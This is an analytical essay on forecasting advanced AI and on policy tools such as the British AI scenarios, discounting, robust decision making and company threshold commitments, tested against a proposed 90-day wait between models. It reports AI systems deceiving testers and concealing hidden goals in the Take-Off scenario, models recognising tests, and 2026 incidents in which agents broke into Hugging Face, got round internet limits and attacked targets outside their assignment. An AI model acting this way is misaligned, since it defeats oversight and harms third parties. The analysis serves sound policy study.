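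Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has earlier dates. Its users estimate when AI will meet lists of specific conditions, one for "weakly general AI" and a harder one for the "first general AI system", which includes a robotics test. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, report that these forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the harder one. The forecast for the harder one had therefore moved about two years later, although part of the difference may come from rounding in the RAND figure.

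Forecasters may choose a later date for general AI because they have reread the question's conditions or realised that nobody has built the required robot, even if AI has not disappointed them. A system must meet every condition, so it could transform office work years before Metaculus counted it as general AI.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the overall shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people read the same test results and each other's forecasts. A single impressive AI model can therefore shift all three. They acknowledge that too few long-range AI forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to know which method works.

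### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures progress without asking anyone for a date. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of approximately this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

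Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. It also fails half of two-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for two hours.

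GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

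A forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 44 hours after a year, or roughly one working week. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Both doubling times come from the same data, and the forecaster has to decide how much of the past to include.

METR can no longer tell which trend line the newest models are following. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, so small changes in the fitted curve can shift the estimate a lot. Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive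 because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one.

Software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring suit AI unusually well, and even a perfect measurement of a model's horizon would cover only its capability, not whether a company will use it or whom it will replace. The 2026 AI100 panel noted that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data, although horizons had doubled repeatedly over several years.

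### Predictions that help themselves come true

People extrapolated technological trends far into the future long before computers existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling of coal extraction as evidence of a general "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

Fisher and Severini (2025) use this history in *Making AI Inevitable* to argue that disagreements about AI's future are largely about how technology changes societies, not about the machines. They distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it *must*. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, belonged to the second group. In 1983 he was confident a radical break was coming, although he could not say which technical process would cause it.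 The inventor Ray Kurzweil later conceded that each technology eventually levels off, but argued that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. This argument is hard to refute because a believer can treat any slowdown as a pause before the next technology.

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, are also concerned that such beliefs can help fulfil themselves. A company or government that believes AI is coming whatever anyone does has good reason to get there first, and the resulting race makes the prediction more likely to come true. The energy planners Collingridge described similarly built power stations for a demand that their own forecasts had helped to create. METR's trend line also depends on developers choosing to keep paying for larger models and more computing power.

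This criticism applies most strongly to claims of inevitability, and less to forecasters who give a probability and say what would change it. Fisher and Severini do not measure how much the belief has increased investment, and companies would presumably build AI without that belief as long as customers paid. The belief also does not always speed up development. Altman and Amodei both expect very powerful AI, and in November 2026 both used that expectation to argue for limits.

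Predictions can also affect people outside the industry. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel, which wants society to decide AI's course collectively, cited an experiment in which people became less politically active after hearing that AI was replacing jobs. If this also happens outside experiments, forecasts of mass job losses could weaken opposition to those losses, even if the forecasts were wrong when made.

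## Government and research scenarios for AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. A government cannot wait for forecasters to agree, but it can test its plans against several scenarios.

### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the procedure in unusual detail. The office, which advises British ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts.

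The team began with 27 questions about AI that seemed important and hard to answer. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Each became an axis with two plausible extremes. The capability axis, for example, ran from AI that answered requests under human supervision to AI that set its own goals and improved itself.

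Two extremes on each of five axes give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. To reduce the number, the team looked for pairs of outcomes that could hardly occur together, a technique called *morphological analysis*. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because each of the other three axes can still go either way. The experts thought, for instance, that people would be reluctant to trust unsafe systems, so wide use was more plausible with safe AI. These checks left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full account of each, including outcomes between the extremes again.

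The experts voted for futures that would be useful to think about, and the office attached no probabilities to them. A policy that works in four of the five scenarios therefore does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of working.

The scenarios also left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could test their own ideas. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require such action, so none of the scenarios was largely favourable.

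### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. They still end in 2030, so they look four years ahead instead of seven, and each now has a short outlook to 2040. The team made job losses a separate axis, bringing the total to six, and scored each axis from 1 to 5.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
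|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Augmented Growth is new and fairly hopeful. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise it and employment holds up. Take-Off combines two of the older scenarios. In this scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the leading system has acquired hidden goals that make it resist human control.

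None of the 2023 scenarios combined unsafe AI with wide use, because the experts thought the two fit together poorly. Take-Off combines them by having people trust the system because it conceals its goals, and governments dismiss the warnings because they are in a race. A coherence check can therefore exclude a future just because the participants have not thought of how it might happen.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability, but in AI Disappoints, AI in 2030 struggles with multi-step tasks, while in Slow Burn it writes nearly all computer code. The lowest level of AI capability that the office considers plausible for 2030 has risen considerably in under three years.

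The 2023 scenarios also included imagined turning points in 2025, but the office did not publish the report until April of that year.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Investors withdraw, causing a brief financial crisis | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI abroad | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival to Western models in January 2025 |
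| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts the supply of chips, and open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power | No such cut occurred, but Chinese developers took the lead in models with published weights |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose models kept improving and began to work as agents |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new design ends doubts about further progress | Developers made large gains by training models to reason before answering |

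Scenarios are not forecasts, so the set should be judged as a whole by how well it prepared readers for what happened. It did this quite well for cheap Chinese AI and fast progress, but badly at the slow end of the range. Parts of the fast scenarios have also happened early. Knife's Edge describes testers who, by about 2030, cannot tell whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test. Apollo Research reported that problem with a real model in 2026.

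### The 90-day wait in five futures

The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask whether a policy would still work in each scenario, where it would fail, and which remedies come up in more than one scenario. The proposed 90-day wait can serve as a test case for these questions.

The proposed delay has its best chance in the Augmented Growth scenario. AI agents there do much of the work of developing new models, so there is something to delay, and allied governments already share safety standards to which they could add a waiting period. But these governments find it hard to confirm that other countries comply, so they would need a way to inspect developers.

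Enforcement would be easier in Transformation Economy, where two American companies make the systems that most people use. But the main harm there is unemployment, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. A 90-day gap between models would delay some of those job losses but not prevent them.

In Open Frontier, anyone can download a capable model and adapt it. A rule for large American developers would miss many of the people building successor models, and some of the best models would come from China. The delay would matter least in Slow Burn, because shortages of data and computing power already slow research. Companies might hardly notice it, but they would probably still cite Chinese competition when they asked Congress to repeal the rule.

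Supporters of the wait have the Take-Off scenario in mind, because in it AI is rapidly building better AI. But the leading system in that scenario deceives its testers, so it could pass 90 days of ordinary tests. The US government also controls access to the system, in partnership with the companies, and fears losing a race with China. It would therefore be regulating itself and would have a strong reason to grant exemptions.

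Augmented Growth and Take-Off suggest the same amendment, to pay for better ways of checking what developers and their models are doing. In Take-Off, dangerous systems arrive in 2029, so these methods would be needed by then. Congress cannot judge from these scenarios how likely each future is, and it needs some idea of that before deciding how much delay to accept.

Officials can also weaken the test by using only some of the scenarios. Britain's health department used only the three with more capable AI, reasoning that advanced AI would exist and that the main question was how the health service would use it. This let the department look more closely at issues such as dependence on foreign suppliers. But a plan to replace staff with AI might pass in all three scenarios and still leave hospitals short of staff if progress slowed, as it does in the two scenarios the department left out.

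### Do scenarios improve decisions?

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across the British government have used the scenarios, which remain in regular demand. This is evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, but not that the scenarios improved their decisions. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar decisions made by similar teams with and without scenarios, and wait to see how those decisions turned out.

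Experiments provide more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with 252 management students. Those who had worked through a scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded and made better decisions on the study's measure. This is encouraging, but students working on a set problem do not answer to a minister or wait ten years to see the outcome.

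The evidence that vivid stories mislead people is older. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first:

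P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The forecasters nevertheless gave the first an average probability of 0.14 per cent and the second 0.47 per cent. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

Using several scenarios does not necessarily solve this problem. When Philip Tetlock asked experts to think through scenarios for the future of Canada, they found so many of them believable that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among experts who were usually the most open-minded, because they were good at imagining how each scenario could come true.

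Britain's Government Office for Science saw something similar when it showed its 2023 scenarios to 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Participants found the risks of AI more tangible than the opportunities. The office acknowledges that the design of the scenarios probably contributed to this, although participants had already voiced more worry than excitement before seeing them. No comparison group read hopeful scenarios, so the size of the design's effect is unknown.

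Together, these studies support using scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan, but give good reason not to ask people who have just read the scenarios how likely each future is. A committee that wants probabilities could collect them beforehand, or from people who have not read the scenarios.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a different kind of scenario that follows a single timeline. A fictional American company automates its own research during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills humanity, and in the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

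*AI 2027*'s writers said they were highly uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one makes people work out how events would fit together and gives critics something definite to dispute.

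A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step added to it. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. It could still be the most likely single path, because every equally detailed alternative may be even less likely.

*AI 2027* was only partly a forecast, though its dates make it look like one. Lifland says the overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, a year later than the one in the title. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings of its timelines.

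Unlike most scenario writers, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far various quantities moved with how far the team had predicted they would move in the same period. Overall, progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though the team later thought the figure was closer to 75 per cent.

One of the predictions was that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software faults, by mid-2025. The best models that August scored about 75 per cent. The predictions also covered uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers. The AI Futures Project admits that its starting figure for early 2025 was too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from overestimating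 the starting point rather than from slow progress afterwards.

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, events it places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would take 44 months and arrive at the end of 2028. But this calculation leaves out the story's central claim that progress will accelerate once AI does the research. The grades for 2025 cover the period before that acceleration, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence for it.

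The team was also grading its own predictions, and it could grade only those whose outcomes somebody had measured. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Another doubted that scores on coding tasks show when AI could take over software engineering, which involves much more than separate tasks.

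Supporters point to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar account of the years to 2026, and Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. The exceptions include his predictions that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and that AI propaganda would rise, which did not happen. This record is a good reason to read his next scenario with care, but it is one success, judged by a colleague, and forecasters who did well are more likely to be remembered than those who did not.

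*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic's reply, sensibly puts rival predictions on record. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 already casts doubt on the first prediction, but "particularly scary" and "meaningfully" are vague enough that both sides could claim to be right.

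### Other scenarios, and what governments do with them

International bodies have mostly preferred a range of scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a study the same month with four possibilities for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British scenarios divide the possibilities in a similar way, but they are not independent, since the British team cites Bengio's report.

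A range this wide is unlikely to be wrong, but it does little to help a legislator choose between policies that suit different parts of it. It is mainly useful for identifying plans that depend on one rate of progress. The Centre for Future Generations, a think-tank in Brussels, uses the concentration of advanced AI development as a second axis in its own five scenarios. This helps because a rule designed for two companies may not work for 200.

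It is less clear how much any of this affects national plans. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines how well countries' AI strategies connect their aims, foresight and measures. It lists eight methods that governments commonly use for technology foresight: trend extrapolation, Delphi studies, scenarios, horizon scanning, technology roadmaps, expert panels, public workshops and *cross-impact analysis*, which estimates how one event would change the chance of another. Countries differed notably in how they linked foresight to practical planning, and strategies with ethical aims often lacked the regulations to match.

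The study gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies, so its findings are best read as impressions. They agree with earlier research it reviews, which found that foresight exercises in several European countries significantly influenced research funding priorities but had little influence on regulation. Azin and Zandhessami also mention a mismatch between long-term foresight and short political cycles, and the separation of foresight teams from the officials who carry out policy.

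### Why the stories stop at 2030

The scenarios in the British, OECD and Bengio studies all end in 2030, and most of *AI 2027* covers less than three years. A child born when the British office published its latest scenarios will be four in 2030 and 14 when the outlooks end. Most people in future generations will be born after that.

There is a good case for not extending AI scenarios far into the future. Parts of the 2023 set were out of date within three years, and the Government Office for Science warns that outcomes become much more uncertain towards 2040. An account of life with AI in 2100 would be mostly invented, and the experiments suggest that its details would make readers find it more convincing than they should.

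Uncertainty alone is a weak excuse, though, because the office itself recommends scenarios for uncertainty that more data cannot resolve. Its outlooks to 2040 also mention changes that could last much longer, including a small elite owning most of the wealth and people losing influence as they hand more decisions to AI. The outlooks give each change a few sentences and don't explain what would keep it in place or how a later government might reverse it.

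Writers could fill much of this gap without inventing the world of 2100, by ending the story in 2030 and asking which of its features would be hardest to undo by 2050. Ranking features this way would give different results from ranking them by the damage done so far. In Slow Burn, the AI market crashes in 2028 but has mostly recovered by 2030. In Open Frontier, developers have published the weights of models that criminals can turn into weapons, and no later government could recall the copies.

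## Making decisions about AI when foresight is weak

Scenarios can expose the weak points of a plan, but a government still has to choose which plan to follow. It can put a present value on distant effects, look for a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, keep its options open, or decide in advance what would make it act.

### What a distant harm counts for today

Economists compare costs and benefits that fall in different years by *discounting* them. A harm of size H in t years, at a yearly discount rate r, has a present value of

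H ÷ (1 + r)^t.

At a constant discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a harm of £1 billion counts as about £32 million if it occurs in 100 years and about £1 million if it occurs in 200. An official using that rate should refuse to spend £2 million today to prevent the harm 200 years away.

HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance, *Discounting*, builds the 3.5 per cent discount rate from three parts: 2 points for economic growth, because an extra pound matters less to richer people, 1 point for catastrophes and similar risks, and 0.5 points for impatience. The allowance for impatience is the hardest to defend to people not yet born. On its own, it makes a benefit count for 39 per cent less just because it arrives a century later.

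The Treasury lowers the discount rate for later years because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2 or 5 per cent. £1 received in 100 years is worth 13.8p today at 2 per cent and 0.8p at 5 per cent, an average of 7.3p. A constant rate of about 2.7 per cent would give the same average value, well below the 3.5 per cent midpoint. Tarsney's argument about averaging survival chances works in the same way.

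*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the Treasury, recommended lower discount rates, starting at 3 per cent. It also proposed a special schedule, starting at 1.5 per cent, for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparation, that bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble. Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September that the Treasury would cut the main rate to 3 per cent.

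| Schedule | £1 billion harm in 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | £32 million | £1 million |
| Official rates of February 2026 (3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5%) | £51 million | Not counted |
| Official sensitivity test, without impatience | £77 million | £13 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects (3%, 2.5%, 2.25%) | £78 million | Separate analysis |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance (1.5%, 1%, 0.75%) | £339 million | Separate analysis |

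Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited the ordinary calculation to 125 years, which excludes the harm in 200 years. A programme to contain runaway AI agents might qualify as social insurance. If it did, preventing the harm in 100 years would count for more than four times as much as under the standard schedule. The classification could therefore matter more than the cut to 3 per cent.

Discounting works reasonably well for a data centre's emissions or a new power line, but badly for advanced AI, because the discount rate depends on growth and AI could change growth. With Freeman and Groom's figures, the rate before any premium for a project's own risk is 1.25 times the growth in consumption per person. If AI raised that growth to 5 per cent a year, the £1 billion harm in 100 years would count as £2.3 million today. If AI instead made people poorer by 0.5 per cent a year, the same harm would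 count as £1.9 billion, because it would fall on people worse off than we are. An analyst who picks a rate is therefore assuming how AI will affect growth, which is what the study is supposed to investigate.

Freeman and Groom recognise this problem. They want a full welfare analysis, instead of a standard discount rate, for projects that could transform the economy and for effects more than 125 years away. They also think irreversible outcomes, "such as extinction or lock-in", should be assessed with methods that account for the value of keeping options open.

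### Impact statements for posterity

John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* proposes that legislators publish a *posterity impact statement* for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. The model is the environmental impact statement, in which a developer must describe the damage a project may do and commit to a plan for reducing it. Legislatures could require the statement for every bill, or only when a court or a minority of members asks for one.

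The statement would apply no discount for impatience and would have no final year. Its writers could ignore a distant effect only if they had no reason to think it more likely under the bill than under the alternatives. Greaves would let them leave out these effects too, because they cancel out. They would still have to include the harder cases, where there are serious reasons on both sides.

The statement would have to set out the arguments for and against the 90-day wait and explain what Congress could do if a less careful developer took the lead. The bill's opponents, who have good reason to look for mistakes, could then read those arguments, which a present value would hide inside one number.

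John and MacAskill distinguish two ways of holding legislators responsible. Under "soft" liability, the only penalty is embarrassment, while under "hard" liability legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. But an insurer would need a probability to set the premium, and for advanced AI, estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. If a bill had a one in 1,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of damage, the fair premium would be £1 billion, which no legislator could pay. Soft liability is more practical, though experience in Wales suggests that public bodies can complete such paperwork without changing their decisions.

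The nearest precedent is a bill that Lord Bird introduced in the British Parliament. It would have made public bodies publish an assessment covering generations at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they did not need one. It never became law, so there is no record of what such assessments achieve.

### Robust decision making

An official who cannot say which future is likely can still look for a policy that does acceptably well in most possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes how to do this with computers, an approach researchers now call *robust decision making*.

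The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the available options, the results that matter and the main uncertainties. The analysts then build a model that connects these and test every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without giving any future a probability. For each run they calculate the option's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best option for that future. They look for the conditions common to an option's failures, change the option to cope with them, and run the model again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another option became the better choice.

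Lempert and his colleagues tested policies on economic growth and pollution across a range of possible futures for the 21st century. Every policy they fixed in advance did badly in some of those futures. A policy that set a near-term target for cutting pollution, and let later governments relax it if it proved too expensive, did much better.

The method's best-known practical uses are in water planning. In the 2000s, RAND researchers tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies an area east of Los Angeles, in about 200 simulated futures. The plan tended to fail in futures where the climate became drier, the region could import less water, and less rain soaked into the ground. It became less vulnerable when the researchers added early measures to save water and a programme to monitor conditions and expand supplies if necessary. This improvement has been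 shown only in the model, because the region cannot try both plans under the same conditions.

A small version for AI might compare three policies in three futures. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better for people alive in 2060.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, and checks find serious faults | Fast progress, and a careless foreign rival gains | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
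| No wait | 80 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Fixed 90-day wait | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Wait that is shorter after an outside inspection | 78 | 55 | 45 | 5 |

The flexible wait is not the best policy in any of these futures, but it scores close to the best in each. That result depends on competent inspectors. If they missed the faults in the second future and the flexible wait's score there fell to 25, its largest regret would rise to 35, and the fixed wait would be the safer choice. The committee should therefore find out how good the inspectors are before it writes the exemption.

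The table can also narrow the question for forecasters. Suppose everyone gives slow progress a 40 per cent chance but disagrees about how to divide the other 60. Without inspectors, the fixed wait does better on average than no wait if the second future has more than about a 27 per cent chance. Forecasters then need only decide whether its chance is above or below that figure.

The method's main weakness is how it scores policies. Hydrologists can model roughly what happens to a reservoir when rainfall drops by a tenth, but no comparable model connects a 90-day wait with human control of AI in 2060. Testing 1,000 futures does not help if they all share the same mistaken assumption. For AI, the method is more useful for finding what a policy depends on than for ranking policies.

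### The value and the cost of waiting

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they can later correct. Economists call the value of that flexibility *option value* and have a way of estimating it.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model. If the model is safe, publication brings benefits worth 100. If criminals can turn it into a weapon, publication does harm worth 300, and nobody can recall the copies. The chance of the second case is 20 per cent. Publishing now is worth

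0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If the company waits a year and learns for certain whether the model is safe, it publishes the model only if it is safe. The delay reduces the benefit to 90, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72. But if the company learns nothing during the year and publishes anyway, waiting is worth only 12, which is less than publishing at once. In this example, waiting is better than publishing at once if the tests would catch more than about 13 per cent of dangerous models without rejecting safe ones.

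The case for slowing AI development depends on what people would do with the extra time. Supporters hope that engineers would find better ways to check and control AI systems, and that legislators would catch up. They can also argue that a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. Critics reply that researchers learn most about AI safety by studying the most capable models, and that a pause would stop developers from building them. Chips could also accumulate during a pause, so progress could jump when the pause ended.

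How much delay is worth accepting also depends on whose interests count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if all future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so even that delay would use up only a small share of its future. Tarsney found this kind of reasoning fragile because it relies on an enormous future that may never happen.

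People alive now have more to lose from delay. About 15 million people die in any 90 days. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a guess made only for illustration, postponing it by 90 days would lead to 1.5 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of human extinction by about one in 5,500 would save the same number of lives on average, counting only people alive today. If companies had to wait 90 days before each of ten successive models, the total delay would be about two and a half years, and the reduction in risk would have to be ten times as large to make up for it. Many people who worry about AI think careful checking could reduce the risk by that much, but many sceptics think the entire risk is smaller than that.

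Delay can harm later generations too, if it slows discoveries they would have built on. Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting, list further drawbacks of acting too early. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and obstacles to open development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. That concentration might last for generations. They add that nobody can count the innovations researchers never pursued, so legislators tend to give these drawbacks too little weight.

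### Triggers set in advance

Deciding beforehand what evidence would justify action is an attractive compromise. It avoids acting on a false alarm, and it should prevent long delays between evidence and action like those with leaded petrol.

In a report that language models mostly drafted, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments need not agree on when AGI will arrive, because some preparations are useful whatever the date, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test models. Other policies should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should depend on what a model has been shown to do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but legislators have to create the programmes years earlier so that they are ready when needed.

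One proposal is to track five things: how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it automates, its effect on productivity, spending on computing power, and capabilities that matter to national security. Two of the proposal's examples are specific enough to use as triggers. Governments should rethink their longer timelines for AI progress if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

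Neither trigger is easy to apply. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days from there, they would reach two working weeks by October 2026. If they doubled every 196 days, they would reach it by the summer of 2027. But two weeks is far beyond what METR can measure reliably, so a government using the two-week trigger could not tell whether AI had reached it.

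Whether the second trigger has been met depends on what counts as automating research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, which is above the threshold. It also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. That is below the threshold, but the share had been under 1 per cent in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work for the second.

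The RAND report's descriptions of the state of AI also went out of date within months. Early in 2026, the report placed AI well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier. A trigger tied to a particular test can become obsolete while a legislature is still debating it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and other tests that once seemed remarkable, and that no single result changed policy dramatically. They want triggers to prompt a reassessment, with the response left open. Leaving it open makes it less likely that a flawed test will force a bad decision, but it also lets a government that does not want to act reassess the evidence and carry on as before.

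### What happened to the companies' thresholds

AI companies have gone further than RAND recommends by making *threshold commitments*, promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk.

Anthropic adopted the first well-known version in 2023, promising to pause the development of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It promised regular reports on risk instead, which may help outsiders judge the danger but do not oblige the company to stop.

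One of OpenAI's thresholds was still in force when a model reached it. The company's 2025 framework defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability and called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level, and it paused all internal work on the model except work that met stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

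The threshold did lead OpenAI to tighten its controls and narrow the release, and a company with no threshold might have done neither. But the halt was partial and short, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough. Those safeguards matter. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with the filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment.

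Companies also stopped work several times in 2026 for reasons other than a threshold:

| Announced or reported | What the company did | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic reported pausing riskier training for several weeks and halting outside hacking tests | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
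| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

Three of these steps followed incidents, the fourth followed tests of an existing model, and none followed a forecast. AP links the September pause to a different incident, in which agents had probed US government websites, but the pause still followed an incident. Even OpenAI's partial halt in early August came after the company had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so the threshold was not the only pressure on the company.

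OpenAI responded to the break-in at Hugging Face within weeks, much faster than regulators acted on leaded petrol. But responding to incidents protects later generations only if people can recover from the first serious one, as they could from this break-in. They could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

The record is also short and incomplete. Outsiders cannot see the cases where a company changed or abandoned a model early because it expected the model to cross a threshold, and those cases would be the commitments' greatest successes.

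### Promises under competition

Any company could use Anthropic's reason for weakening its pledge, so it is worth testing with some invented figures. Suppose five developers each create a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would affect everyone, making the combined chance 4.9 per cent. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. But if the other four rush to win its customers and their risk rises to 1.3 per cent each, the total becomes 5.1 per cent, and stopping has made the world slightly more dangerous.

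The argument holds only if rivals would respond by taking more risks. Anthropic has not shown whether they would, and it has a financial interest in concluding that it should continue. It could also have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 Anthropic had far more revenue to lose, and the models were closer to the danger the promise addressed. A commitment is most needed at that point, but a company can still change a promise it wrote for itself.

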